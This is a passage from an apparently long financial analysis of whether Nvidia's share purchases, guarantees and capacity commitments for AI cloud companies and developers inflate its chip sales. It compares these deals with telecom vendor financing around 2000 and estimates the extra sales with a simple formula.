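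But CoreWeave might have had to pay even more without Nvidia. Its shareholders' equity, the value of its assets minus what it owes, was $4.8 billion at the end of March, and would have been about $2.8 billion without Nvidia's money. CoreWeave's debt was about five times its equity. Without the investment it would have been nine times, and some lenders would probably have been reluctant to lend at that ratio.

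Outside investors soon committed about eight times what Nvidia had invested in January. CoreWeave arranged the newest equipment loan, for up to $8.5 billion, in March. In April it sold $4 billion of convertible notes, the $2.8 billion of senior notes and $1 billion of shares. The April share buyers paid $109 a share, 25 percent more than Nvidia had. Nvidia's investment may have given them confidence, but CoreWeave had also just signed a very large contract with Meta.

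Nvidia's backing probably matters more to younger companies, such as the data center startups Kahn described, than to CoreWeave. Lenders already know CoreWeave well and can judge it by its contracts and repayment record.

### Nebius and IREN

In March 2026, Nvidia agreed to invest $2 billion in Nebius, an AI cloud company based in Amsterdam. Nebius plans to install more than 5 gigawatts of Nvidia systems by the end of 2030, the same target as CoreWeave.

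Nvidia made a similar deal with IREN, which began as a bitcoin miner. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $2.1 billion, and the two companies plan to build up to 5 gigawatts of data centers to DSX, a standard Nvidia design that uses mostly Nvidia hardware. *Nvidia Just Crossed $40 Billion in AI Equity Bets* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Matthew Bryson, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, as saying that deals like this one fall "squarely into the circular investment theme".

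At the Ohio prices, each of these plans would also need at least $175 billion of equipment, so Nvidia's money would again cover about 1 percent of the cost. But the plans are targets, and IREN's is a maximum. Both companies would have to raise far more money than they have so far to build on this scale.

Nolan argues that Nvidia makes these investments mainly to defend its position against rival chips. If that is right, Nebius and IREN might have built some of this capacity anyway, but with fewer Nvidia chips.

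### Nscale

The British AI cloud company Nscale relies on Nvidia more heavily. Nvidia received warrants in one of its early funding rounds and owns more than 5 percent of the company in nonvoting shares, according to 杨 (2026) in *AI数据中心公司Nscale公开递交美股IPO申请，英伟达持股超5%*. In September 2026, Nscale arranged more than $3 billion of convertible financing, which investors can turn into shares. Its first prospectus for a stock market listing put Nvidia's part at $1 billion, but the true figure was $2 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*, which cites Bloomberg. Nvidia therefore provided more than half of the money.

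Nscale lost $1.69 billion on revenue of $307.5 million in the first nine months of 2026. Its debt grew from $137.4 million at the end of June to $5.5 billion at the end of September. It had signed $105.8 billion of contracts, but only about $6.4 billion of them were active.

The largest contract is with Anthropic, which agreed to rent up to $44.6 billion of computing power at a campus in West Virginia. Nscale needs at least another $30 billion to build the campus. Nvidia was in talks in late October to guarantee billions of dollars of debt for the project, according to Dina (2026), in *Huang told Nscale to ‘try less sleep’*. Anthropic can withdraw from the contract if Nscale misses a deadline for raising the money.

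Nscale's lenders want assurance that Anthropic will be the tenant, and Anthropic wants assurance that Nscale has the money. A guarantee from Nvidia could satisfy both, and the campus might not go ahead without it. If so, Nvidia's support would lead to chip purchases that would not otherwise happen, at least at that site.

It would also expose Nvidia to Anthropic in three ways. If Anthropic failed, Nvidia could lose its stake in the company, see its investment in Nscale fall in value and have to pay Nscale's lenders. Nscale told investors that, despite these ties, Nvidia does not have to give it priority for chips, better prices or early access to new products.

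### Meta as a tenant

Meta rents computing power from CoreWeave as well as building its own data centers. It has two large contracts:

- a six-year agreement worth up to $14.2 billion, according to Parameter
- an initial commitment of about $21 billion, signed on March 31, 2026, for capacity through 2032.

Meta's commitment under the second contract depends on CoreWeave delivering the capacity and meeting service requirements, according to the filing reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. Together the contracts are worth about $35 billion, equal to roughly a quarter of CoreWeave's $132.5 billion backlog of contracted revenue in September.

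Meta also rents from Nebius, under a five-year contract worth about $3 billion signed in November 2025 and another worth up to $27 billion signed in March 2026. In the second, Meta reserved $12 billion of capacity outright and agreed to buy up to $15 billion more if Nebius does not sell it to others. The agreement to buy unsold capacity is probably the commitment of up to $14.72 billion that appears in Meta's accounts. Nvidia made the same kind of commitment to CoreWeave, for a smaller amount.

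Meta also pays for Nvidia chips indirectly through these rentals. The CoreWeave contracts alone should bring in about $6 billion a year once all the capacity is running, and CoreWeave will use part of that to repay what it borrowed for chips. Nvidia's $3 billion investment in Meta is even smaller relative to Meta's chip purchases and rentals combined.

### The case for the AI cloud companies

CoreWeave's main defense is that it builds for customers who have already signed contracts. Chief executive Michael Intrator wrote in his 2025 letter to shareholders that CoreWeave's instinct was to "never outrun our contracts". No customer made up more than 35 percent of its backlog by the end of 2025, compared with 85 percent at the start of the year. In the first quarter of 2026, 98 percent of its revenue came from customers with commitments.

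Rental prices also support CoreWeave's case. According to Fortune (2026), Intrator said in August that prices for Nvidia's newest chips were "setting new highs" and that older chips were renting at prices last seen years ago. If Nvidia's money had led cloud companies to buy chips that nobody needed, the extra supply should have pushed rental prices down, starting with the oldest chips.

IREN can make a similar argument. Nolan writes that large cloud companies have signed contracts that require them to pay IREN whether or not they use its capacity. Such customers, as well as Meta and Microsoft, can pay from profitable businesses that do not depend on Nvidia.

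But other customers depend on outside investors, including Nvidia. OpenAI expanded its agreement with CoreWeave by $6.5 billion in 2025, and Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI a few months later. The signed agreement is good evidence that OpenAI wants the computing power, but it may need to keep raising money to pay for it. The same is true of Anthropic's contract with Nscale, which makes up more than 40 percent of everything Nscale has signed.

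## Telecom equipment makers' loans to customers around 2000

Like today's AI cloud companies, new telephone and internet carriers in the late 1990s needed expensive equipment before they had earned much money. The equipment makers Lucent, Nortel and Cisco promised them billions of dollars in loans. Many of the carriers went bankrupt from 2000 onward, and the equipment makers' sales collapsed. Critics of the AI deals often cite this precedent, usually with Lucent as the main example.

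### How the loans worked

Changes in technology and regulation set off a telecom boom in 1997, according to Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*. New carriers had to build a network before they could charge anyone for using it, and many expected their suppliers to help. The loans generally worked like this:

1. A carrier asked equipment makers to include long-term financing in their bids for its network.
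2. The winning supplier promised a loan, which the carrier could draw in stages if it met agreed targets.
3. The carrier spent the money on the supplier's equipment. The supplier recorded revenue if it was reasonably confident of repayment.
4. The supplier sold the loan to a bank or other investor when it could, which freed it to lend to the next carrier.

Leslie Rogers, who ran Lucent's customer finance in North America, told a conference in 1998 that "vendors are not partners with an equity stake in carriers" and that vendors expected to be repaid. But so many carriers wanted loans that vendors competed for orders by offering to lend, according to RCR Wireless' *VENDORS UNDER CONSTRAINTS TO FUND CARRIERS* (1998).

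A supplier could lend more than the price of its equipment. Nortel's financing, for example, sometimes covered installation and customers' working capital as well as its own products. Suppose a supplier lends a carrier $130, and the carrier spends $100 on equipment that cost $50 to make and $30 on installation and wages. The supplier reports a gross profit of $50. If the carrier fails and the supplier recovers only $30, the supplier has lost $50, because it spent $50 making the equipment and $30 funding the installation and wages.

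### What the suppliers lost

Lucent was the world's largest telecom equipment maker in 1999, with revenue of $38.3 billion (Lazonick and March, *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies*). By September 2000 it had promised customers $6.7 billion in loans and $1.4 billion in guarantees (Lucent Technologies, *Form 10-K*, 2001). Nortel had $5.2 billion of customer financing at the end of 2000 (Nortel Networks, *Form 10-K* for 2001). Cisco (2001) reported $1.9 billion.

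| | Lucent | Nortel | Cisco |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer financing | $8.1 billion (September 2000) | $5.2 billion (December 2000) | $1.9 billion (July 2001) |
| As a share of a year's revenue | 21% (fiscal 1999 revenue) | 18% | 9% |
| Fall in sales from a year earlier | 26% (quarter to December 2000) | 38% (2001) | 32% (quarter to October 2001) |

By September 2000, customers had used only $2.0 billion of the $8.1 billion in financing Lucent had made available. That $2.0 billion, about 5 percent of Lucent's annual revenue, understates the sales Lucent had helped finance because it excludes loans Lucent had already sold to banks.

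Then the carriers began to fail. Winstar, a wireless broadband company with a $2 billion financing deal from Lucent, filed for bankruptcy in April 2001. According to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*, Winstar sued Lucent for $10 billion, claiming that Lucent had broken the deal and forced it into bankruptcy, but Lucent denied this. The Australian phone company One.Tel collapsed the next month, and Lucent was left owning a nearly finished mobile network. Jato, an internet carrier with a $50 million credit line from Lucent, had already run out of cash. The investor Tunguz counts 47 local carriers that failed.

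Lucent set aside $2.2 billion in fiscal 2001 for customer loans and other unpaid bills. About $1.3 billion of that was for three projects, including Winstar's and One.Tel's. Lucent set aside another $1.3 billion the next year and recovered $223 million in 2003. Nortel's losses were similar in proportion. By the end of 2002, it had set aside $824 million against the $1.12 billion that customers still owed it.

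Suppliers also became less able to pass their loans on to other lenders. Nortel had done this regularly in 1999 and 2000, but found it much harder in 2001, when its customers' credit and its own had worsened. Suppliers therefore had to keep more of the loans just as borrowers were running out of money.

Lucent's revenue fell 69 percent between 1999 and 2002, to $11.8 billion, according to Tunguz. Part of that fall came from selling or spinning off businesses, including its chip division.

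### Loans, overbuilding and improper accounting

Customer loans were only one cause of the collapse. Lucent's $2.2 billion provision was about 11 percent of its $19.9 billion pre-tax loss from continuing operations in fiscal 2001. Restructuring charges were much larger, at $11.4 billion.

The loans probably did more damage through lost sales. When Lucent reported its 26 percent fall in revenue in January 2001, chief financial officer Deborah Hopkins listed "a more selective vendor financing" program among the reasons, according to InternetNews. Some customers evidently bought less without Lucent's money. Hopkins also said Lucent had walked away from unprofitable business, so it is impossible to tell how much of the fall came from lending less.

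A larger problem was that carriers had built too many networks. Couper and colleagues attribute the boom and bust to changes in technology and regulation, which made demand hard to forecast. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, blames US regulators for crowding too many firms into the market. Either explanation could be true even if suppliers had made no loans.

Cisco's experience supports this view. It had lent much less relative to its sales than Lucent, but it still took a $2.25 billion charge for excess inventory in 2001 because demand had suddenly dropped. Cisco reported that by October its quarterly sales were down by almost a third.

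Carriers also had large sources of money besides their suppliers. US carriers with junk credit ratings were raising funds at an annual rate of nearly $45 billion in early 2000, up from $4 billion in 1995, according to Antoniewicz (2001), in *Financing of Publicly-Traded "New Economy" Firms in the United States*. Most of it came from bonds, shares and bank loans. Investors were willing to fund a great deal of overbuilding without the suppliers' help.

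Separately from Lucent's customer loans, the US securities regulator, the SEC, alleged that Lucent employees had offered customers undisclosed credits and side agreements in at least ten transactions in fiscal 2000, and that the company had improperly recorded revenue from those transactions. The loan program itself was legal, and Lucent published its size.

### How the AI deals compare

Like Lucent, Nvidia helps fund customers that might not survive. Tully (2025), an editor at Fortune, wrote that by helping to fund buyers such as OpenAI and CoreWeave, Nvidia is "shaping demand for its own chips" and the risks that come with it. Tunguz compared Lucent with Nvidia in October 2025 and called the similarities "striking" but concluded that "the differences matter".

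Lucent and Nortel mostly made loans to their customers, while Nvidia mostly buys shares and signs guarantees. Share purchases leave customers less fragile than loans do, because a missed loan payment can push a customer into bankruptcy, whereas CoreWeave does not have to repay Nvidia for its shares. But Nvidia's guarantees, such as the one for OpenAI's Ohio lease, are much closer to what Lucent did, since a customer's default could cost Nvidia billions of dollars.

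Defenders of the AI boom often point out that most of the spending comes from rich companies. Hyperscale customers provided 56 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in its latest quarter. But OpenAI and many AI clouds need outside money, much like the junk-rated carriers, whose combined operations used more cash than they brought in.

Telecom equipment makers also had financially strong customers. Carriers with investment-grade ratings spent $82 billion on equipment and other long-lived assets in 2000, while junk-rated carriers spent about $33 billion, according to Antoniewicz. The stronger group accounted for about 71 percent of the combined total, which is more than the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's data center sales. This did not protect the suppliers, because established carriers also cut their spending when growth slowed.

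Better evidence shows that the two periods differ in how much customers use the equipment. Carriers laid far more fiber-optic cable than they needed, and much of it sat unused for years. Nvidia said in November 2025 that its A100 chips, released in 2020, were still heavily used, according to The American Bazaar. CoreWeave's account of rising rental prices in 2026 also suggests that chips are scarce, though some of the companies renting them pay with investors' money. If AI chips did sit idle, they would lose value faster than fiber, which carriers could still use many years later.

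Nvidia has promised its customers more, relative to its sales, than Lucent did. Its guarantees, commitments to buy unsold computing capacity and promised share purchases came to about $170 billion in August 2026. That is about 43 percent of a year's revenue at the pace of its first three quarters, or twice Lucent's percentage. Some of the promised share purchases may be in companies that are not customers, but the total also leaves out the stakes Nvidia already held.

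But Nvidia can afford much larger losses than Lucent could. The $170 billion equals about nine months of Nvidia's pre-tax profit, excluding gains on investments. Lucent's $8.1 billion equaled more than three years of its pre-tax profit from continuing operations at the fiscal 2000 rate.

Lucent was also short of cash well before its customers failed. It reported a large profit in fiscal 1999, but its operations used $1.6 billion in cash that year, partly because customers were slow to pay. By September 2000, customers took an average of 114 days to pay. Nvidia's customers owed it about two months of sales in July 2026, which is much less than 114 days, although the amount had been rising quickly.

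In February 2001, Lucent needed $6.5 billion in new financing to get through the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lucent Secures $6.5 Billion in New Financing*. By August its debt was rated junk. Nvidia's operations bring in far more cash than Lucent's ever did, so a few large customer failures would be unlikely to leave it in the same position.

### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia rejected the comparison in a seven-page memo to Wall Street analysts in November 2025. It denied engaging in vendor financing, according to Yahoo Finance's *Nvidia Says It Isn't Using 'Circular Financing' Schemes*. Reuters' *Nvidia Issues Memo Rebutting Skeptical Analyst* adds that Nvidia used its public disclosures to explain why it was unlike WorldCom, Lucent and Enron, which it called historical accounting frauds.

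Nvidia has a good case that it is not committing fraud, but the comparison with Lucent's loans does not depend on fraud. Nvidia also argued in the memo that its strategic investments were small relative to its revenue and that AI startups raised most of their money from others. The first argument has become much weaker, because Nvidia spent the equivalent of almost a quarter of its revenue on shares in other companies in the first half of its current fiscal year. As for the second, the telecom carriers also raised most of their money from outside investors and still failed.

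Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against the US housing market before 2008, replied, "I am not claiming Nvidia is Enron. It is clearly Cisco." The Cisco comparison is better in several ways. Cisco had $18.5 billion in cash and investments in July 2001, and its operations had generated $6.4 billion in cash over the previous year. It could easily survive its customers' failures, but its sales still fell.

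Cisco also owned shares in other technology companies. Its unrealized gains on publicly traded shares fell by $5.76 billion in that fiscal year, more than twice its inventory charge. Nvidia could face both kinds of loss because it owns large stakes in AI companies and has made very large commitments to its suppliers.

### Which AI companies resemble the failed carriers?

None of the carriers that failed closely resembles Meta, which is far more profitable. Even WorldCom, a large carrier that reported profits before going bankrupt in 2002, had inflated those profits through fraud. Meta is more like the established carriers that survived the bust but bought less equipment. Nvidia's $3 billion investment would do little to keep Meta from cutting its purchases in the same way.

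Some AI cloud companies are more like Winstar. *Nvidia's 'I'm Not Enron' memo has people asking a lot of questions* (Lopatto, 2025) describes them as unprofitable companies that have to borrow to expand.

But CoreWeave builds mostly for customers that have already signed contracts, unlike many of the new carriers, which built networks in the hope of finding customers. Nscale may be the closest match to Winstar. Nvidia provided $2 billion of Nscale's recent financing, the same amount as Lucent's deal with Winstar, and Nscale still has to raise far more than that to build its largest project.

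## Whether supplier money inflates AI spending

Supplier money inflates AI spending only to the extent that it leads to purchases that would not otherwise have happened, an effect economists call additionality. Meta could have bought the same chips without Nvidia's $3 billion, but Nscale may be unable to build its largest data center without Nvidia's help. Nobody can observe this effect directly, because that would require knowing what each customer would have done without the money.

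### The critics' argument

The economist Baker (2026), in *Nvidia is Melting Down and Other News*, writes that Nvidia appears to have sold "the bulk" of its chips to companies it was subsidizing in one way or another. The technology writer Zitron, in *The Hater's Guide To Circular Financing (Part One)*, claims that Nvidia's biggest customers are "for the most part, funded by NVIDIA". Their argument goes roughly like this:

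1. Nvidia supports many of its customers with share purchases, guarantees and other financing.
2. Those customers buy most of its chips.
3. They would buy far fewer chips without the support.
4. Nvidia's sales are therefore much higher than they would be if it kept its distance from its customers, and they will fall if the support ends.

The first premise is true, but Zitron's own figures count against the second. He puts Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Meta at 50 to 60 percent of Nvidia's AI chip sales, and these companies mostly pay from their own profits or borrow on their own credit.

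Critics can still reach a majority by counting the chips that cloud providers buy to serve OpenAI and Anthropic. Much of Microsoft's AI revenue comes from OpenAI, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments* (2026). AI cloud companies are also large buyers. Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) forecast that their capacity would grow from about 3 gigawatts to 8 during 2026. Nvidia earns $25 billion per gigawatt from its Blackwell systems, so the added 5 gigawatts would bring in $125 billion, about a third of its revenue over the past four quarters. But many AI clouds rent their chips to Microsoft or Meta, and not all of them have Nvidia's support.

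The second premise also depends on what counts as support. Nvidia said in October that it would invest in Meta, so a broad definition would count all of Meta's purchases from Nvidia, perhaps $42 billion a year, as supported because of a single $3 billion investment. Adding up the purchases of every supported customer greatly exaggerates how much the support matters.

For the third premise, Baker cites Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, when the company's market value fell to about 30 percent below its October peak. Baker expected a successor to face more scrutiny over financing and therefore to sell fewer chips. But Baker also expected Nvidia to lose alleged sales to Chinese front companies, which some estimates put as high as 20 percent of its total sales and Nvidia puts far lower. Investors may instead have been reacting to that expected loss or to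 the scandal itself. Huang returned in less than two weeks, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026), so Baker's prediction about a successor was never tested.

### The defense

Smith concludes that the AI deals are closer to a carmaker's loans to its customers than to round-tripping. OpenAI pays Nvidia for chips it needs for its business, and Nvidia does not buy anything comparable in return. Nvidia also publishes its cash flows, so investors can see how much it spends on shares. Nvidia announced its $100 billion plan for OpenAI between August and October 2025, and its share price was about the same in both months, so the plan does not seem to have misled investors into paying more.

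Smith thinks Nvidia has two good reasons to fund OpenAI. Nvidia was worth about nine times as much as OpenAI at the time and could raise money far more cheaply. It also relied on four customers for more than half of its revenue in early 2025, and a larger OpenAI would make it less dependent on them.

Nvidia makes a similar case. On the August call, chief financial officer Colette Kress acknowledged that "some will call this circular financing" but said Nvidia saw it differently. She argued that AI developers have demand but lack credit, and added that Nvidia could redeploy its chips to other customers if a developer failed.

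Kress also said the nearly $50 billion that Nvidia had invested in these developers was a small fraction of its expected free cash flow over the same period. But Nvidia's free cash flow was $96.7 billion in the fiscal year to January 2026 and $48.6 billion in the following quarter, so $50 billion is about a third of the total for those 15 months.

Nvidia's description of its support for AI clouds is harder to accept as stated. Nvidia promises to pay for part of a data center's capacity, which Kress said "gives lenders the confidence to underwrite the project". She then said that independent lenders still judge every deal on its own merits and that Nvidia is not making loans. But if Nvidia's promise gives lenders confidence, they are judging Nvidia as well as the project, even if Nvidia isn't lending any money itself.

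Anyone who offers these defenses concedes much of the critics' third premise. If OpenAI needs Nvidia's support to raise enough money for the chips it wants, then that support increases the number of chips it buys. The two sides disagree mainly about whether those extra purchases are a mistake. Mortgages also let people buy houses they could not otherwise afford, which is a problem only if many buyers later cannot pay. Similarly, supplier money can raise AI spending without raising it above what users will eventually pay for.

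The chip shortage gives Nvidia a better argument. In August, it said customers' forecasts implied that its sales would double in the next fiscal year, but it expected growth of only about 70 percent because it could not make enough chips. When every chip has a buyer, a chip sold to CoreWeave is one that another customer cannot buy, so Nvidia's support changes who buys the chips without adding much to the total.

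The shortage does not settle whether supplier money inflates AI spending, though. Extra buyers make it easier for Nvidia to raise prices, as it plans to do next year. Nvidia also decides how much manufacturing capacity to reserve based partly on forecasts that include the customers it supports. The shortage might end if those customers disappeared.

### A measure of extra sales

A simple formula separates the things that critics and defenders disagree about:

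**Extra sales = p × F × (a + m)**

- F is the money the supplier provides.
- a is the fraction of that money that adds to the customer's budget instead of replacing money it would have raised elsewhere.
- m is the outside money that each supplier dollar draws in, counting only money the customer would not otherwise have received.
- p is the share of the additional budget that the customer spends on the supplier's products.

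Suppose a supplier invests $10, lenders then provide $20, and the customer spends all $30 on the supplier's chips. If none of this would have happened without the supplier, a is 1, m is 2 and p is 1, so extra sales are $30. But if the customer could have raised $6 of the $10 from someone else, and the lenders would have provided $15 anyway, a is 0.4 and m is 0.5. Extra sales are then $9, although the payments are the same in both cases.

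The formula leaves out customers that shift purchases from rivals to Nvidia. A developer with a $20 billion chip budget might buy 80 percent of its chips from Nvidia instead of 60 percent because Nvidia owns some of its shares. Nvidia would sell $4 billion more and its rivals $4 billion less, which could make Nvidia look stronger than it is without changing total AI spending.

### Meta, CoreWeave and OpenAI

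The table applies the formula to three of Nvidia's share purchases. All values of p, a and m are assumptions, and the low, middle and high cases show how much the answer depends on them.

| | F | p (assumed) | a + m (assumed low, middle, high) | Extra sales (low, middle, high) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | $3 billion | 0.3 | 0, 0.1, 1 | $0, $0.09 billion, $0.9 billion |
| CoreWeave, January 2026 | $2 billion | 0.67 | 0.2, 1.5, 6 | $0.3 billion, $2 billion, $8 billion |
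| OpenAI | $30 billion | 0.4 | 0.2, 1, 3 | $2.4 billion, $12 billion, $36 billion |

For Meta, a and m should both be close to zero. Investors ordered about five times as many common shares as Meta was selling, so others would almost certainly have bought the shares that Nvidia took. The value of p is 0.3, which is Meta's estimated $42 billion of annual Nvidia purchases divided by its planned capital expenditure of about $140 billion.

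Even if a and p were both 1 and m were 0, extra sales would be only $3 billion. If Meta still provides 9 percent of Nvidia's revenue, $3 billion is about 7 percent of what Meta would buy from Nvidia in a year at the latest quarter's rate, and about 9 percent of what it bought over the past four quarters. Nvidia's revenue over those four quarters totaled $361.7 billion, including the $68.1 billion that Nvidia (2026) reported for the quarter to January.

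For CoreWeave, p is based on Huang's statement in August that a gigawatt of data center costs about $60 billion, of which Nvidia receives $40 billion. The low case assumes that other investors would have replaced four-fifths of Nvidia's money (a = 0.2, m = 0), which is plausible because investors paid 25 percent more for CoreWeave's shares three months later. The middle case assumes that half of Nvidia's money was additional and that each Nvidia dollar drew in another dollar (a = 0.5, m = 1).

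The high case assumes that nobody else would have bought the shares and that lenders insisted on keeping CoreWeave's debt at five times its equity (a = 1, m = 5). CoreWeave would then have bought $8 billion more from Nvidia, about a third of what it probably spends on Nvidia products in 2026. In the middle case, the extra purchases equal 8 percent of that spending. The high case is possible but unlikely, because CoreWeave's lenders seem to care more about its customer contracts than about who owns its shares.

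OpenAI's p is lower because some of its money also goes to staff, electricity and cloud providers' profits. The low case again sets a at 0.2 and m at 0, the middle case sets both at 0.5, and the high case sets a at 1 and m at 2. OpenAI did not reduce its planned purchases when Nvidia cut its investment from $100 billion to $30 billion, which suggests that a is well below 1. Even $36 billion would be about 10 percent of Nvidia's revenue over the past four quarters, and OpenAI would probably spend it over a longer period.

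Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio data center needs a separate calculation. It gives OpenAI no cash, so a is 0, and F is $105 billion, the most Nvidia might have to pay. At $60 billion per gigawatt, the 4.25 gigawatts would cost $255 billion, or 2.4 times the guarantee. If none of the project could have gone ahead without Nvidia, m would be 2.4 and extra sales would be about $170 billion. If OpenAI could have built three-quarters of that capacity elsewhere with Nvidia hardware, extra sales would be about $43 billion.

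Either amount is larger than the combined estimates for all three share purchases, except in their high cases. But these sales would not begin until around 2028, so the guarantee gives more reason to doubt forecasts than past results.

The formula can also be used to check Baker's claim, in the subtitle of a second article on circular financing, that "paying customers to buy your stuff is not profitable". If a supplier's shares in a customer become worthless, a supplier with a gross margin of 75 percent still breaks even when its extra sales are 1.33 times what it invested. In the middle case for CoreWeave, Nvidia would earn $1.5 billion of gross profit on the extra sales and lose $2 billion on the shares. In the high case it would earn $6 billion, far more than it would lose on the shares. Share purchases are therefore more likely to be profitable the more they inflate the supplier's sales,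 and Baker's claim fits best where they have had little effect on sales.

### How the cases compare

| Support | The customer's other ways to pay | Likely effect on purchases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia's investment in Meta | Profits, cash, debt and many other investors | Close to none |
| AMD's warrant for Meta | The same | Moves orders to AMD, with little effect on the total |
| Nvidia's shares in Anthropic | Customers, Amazon, Alphabet and other investors | Mostly affects whose chips Anthropic uses |
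| Nvidia's shares in CoreWeave | Loans and shares backed by customer contracts | Some increase |
| Nvidia's shares in OpenAI | Customers and other investors | Some increase |
| Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI in Ohio | Unclear, since the landlord required the guarantee | Probably a large increase from 2028 |
| Nvidia's proposed guarantee for Nscale | Few, since Nscale still needs at least $30 billion | Could decide whether one campus goes ahead |

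Nvidia's support matters most when the customer is financially weak and the support is a guarantee. Meta's deal revived the dispute, but Meta is financially very strong, and Nvidia bought its shares instead of providing a guarantee.

These judgments apply to individual customers' purchases, not to the whole market. If Nscale cannot build its campus, Anthropic will still want the computing power and may rent it from a company that can pay for the chips itself. Supplier money could therefore raise total spending by much less than it raises Nscale's, or could only make the capacity available sooner.

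### The signal and the pattern

Critics can accept that the Meta purchase caused hardly any sales and still worry about why Nvidia made it. The short seller Jim Chanos found it odd that people describe demand for computing as infinite while "the sellers keep subsidizing the buyers", according to Economist Writing Every Day's *Circular AI Deals Reminiscent of Disastrous Dot.Com Vendor Financing of the 1990s*. A company with more demand than it can meet has no obvious reason to finance its customers' purchases.

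Nvidia's argument about credit fits OpenAI and Nscale but cannot explain its purchase of Meta shares. Competition better explains some of the deals. On the August call, an analyst pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic are both designing their own chips. Nvidia may want to keep them as customers as they gain alternatives.

That explanation is less worrying for AI as a whole, but not necessarily for Nvidia's shareholders. If Nvidia has to fund customers to keep them from choosing other chips, they would pay less without that funding than its 75 percent gross margin suggests. Nvidia would then probably have to lower its prices or keep buying customers' shares.

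The other concern is the number of deals. Anthony Scilipoti of Veritas Investment Research told Quartz that his team had found "another 80–100" circular deals involving Nvidia besides the well-known ones. Each deal may encourage other investors to put in more money. But Nvidia's cash flow statement includes even the stakes too small to report individually, so outsiders can set an upper bound on the total.

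A supplier with many such relationships could also misuse them. Morningstar thinks Nvidia could plausibly push chips onto OpenAI or CoreWeave to reach a quarterly sales target, but does not think Nvidia has done so with OpenAI. It adds that Nvidia has a reason not to overload CoreWeave, because Nvidia must pay for some of the capacity CoreWeave fails to sell. That reason is limited, since Nvidia would earn its profit on the chips immediately, while its payments for unsold capacity would come later and are capped at $6.3 billion.

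Jan Frederik Slijkerman, a technology strategist at the bank ING, told DW that he saw no industry-wide systemic risk in the ties between AI companies. He pointed to the strong finances of Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet. Their financial strength also means that most AI spending does not need supplier money.

### The reported $70 billion

Estimates of how much Nvidia has put into its customers vary widely, partly because some include money that went elsewhere. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) reported that Nvidia used more than $70 billion in cash in the previous fiscal year as it sharply increased its spending on shares of partners and customers. The figure appears to be the sum of three lines in Nvidia's *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026).

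| Spending in the year to January 25, 2026 | Amount | What it paid for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marketable securities | $40.6 billion | Government and corporate bonds, as well as listed shares |
| Stakes in private companies and funds | $17.5 billion | AI developers, other startups and infrastructure funds |
| Groq | $13.0 billion | A deal with an AI chip designer |
| Total | $71.1 billion | |

The first line includes a lot of ordinary cash management. Companies with spare cash routinely buy short-term bonds and replace them as they mature. Nvidia received $26.4 billion that year from marketable securities that matured or that it sold. At year-end, it held about $47 billion of bonds, money market funds and similar assets, compared with $17.7 billion of listed shares.

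Those listed shares had risen in value, so Nvidia probably paid less than $17.7 billion for them. Unless it bought and resold other shares during the year, at least $23 billion of the $40.6 billion must have gone into bonds and similar investments. The Groq deal gave Nvidia chip technology and did not fund a customer.

That leaves at most about $35 billion for stakes in other companies, half the reported total and 16 percent of Nvidia's revenue that year. Not all of it supported customers, since the listed shares include Intel, another chipmaker. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* states that the $17.5 billion went mainly to early-stage startups, including AI developers that buy Nvidia's products directly or through cloud providers, but it does not give a separate figure for those developers.

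### Nvidia's investments in 2026

Nvidia's 2026 equity commitments had passed $40 billion by early May, according to a CNBC tally that Nolan cites. OpenAI accounted for $30 billion of that. Another $3.2 billion was for Corning, which supplies fiber-optic products for Nvidia's systems and is not a customer. Nvidia has since announced or made at least three more investments of known size: $1.5 billion in SB Energy, $2 billion in Nscale and $3 billion in Meta. The total is at least $46.5 billion, excluding its investment in Safe Superintelligence.

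| Compared with | Amount | $46.5 billion as a share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia's revenue, latest quarter | $115.8 billion | 40% |
| Nvidia's revenue, latest four quarters | $361.7 billion | 13% |
| Five largest hyperscalers' capital expenditure, 2026 | Nearly $800 billion | 6% |

Nvidia expected those hyperscalers to spend $1.3 trillion in 2027. Venture capital is also much larger than Nvidia's investments. Nvidia estimates that AI startups raised more than $400 billion in the first half of 2026 and that they spend about 70 percent of the money they raise on computing. Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in the first half of its fiscal year, a period covering nearly the same months. So even if all of that money had gone to startups, other investors would have provided about nine-tenths of what the startups raised.

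Applying the formula to the whole $46.5 billion gives a rough range for its effect on sales. If p is 0.5 and a + m is 1, extra sales are about $23 billion, or 6 percent of Nvidia's revenue over the past four quarters. That share falls to just over 1 percent if a + m is only 0.2, and rises to 19 percent if every Nvidia dollar was additional and drew in two more. The values of p, a and m are again assumptions, and customers may not spend all the money within a year. But even the highest result is far below Baker's "bulk" of Nvidia's sales.

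The share of sales connected to Nvidia's support is likely to grow. In August, Nvidia said the AI developers it expected to support financially would provide roughly a quarter of its business next year. If this quarter's revenue matches last quarter's, 70 percent growth would bring revenue to almost $700 billion next fiscal year, a quarter of which is about $174 billion. Shilov reports that Nvidia has since raised its forecast for that year.

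Nvidia's support for these developers could account for at most a quarter of its sales, because they would buy some chips without it. Nvidia said the rest of its chips would go to customers with investment-grade credit or to companies backed by such customers. These could include AI clouds backed by Nvidia itself, so the total share of sales involving its support may be higher.

### Guarantees and other promises

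Some of the largest totals add promises to cash that Nvidia has already spent. After the August results, the investor Tunguz (2026) counted $581 billion of commitments, guarantees, leases and shares, of which $101 billion was shares. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* lists $279 billion for supply and manufacturing capacity, nearly half as much as Tunguz's total. Nvidia will pay that money to its own suppliers to make chips. It is a bet on future demand but does not help customers pay.

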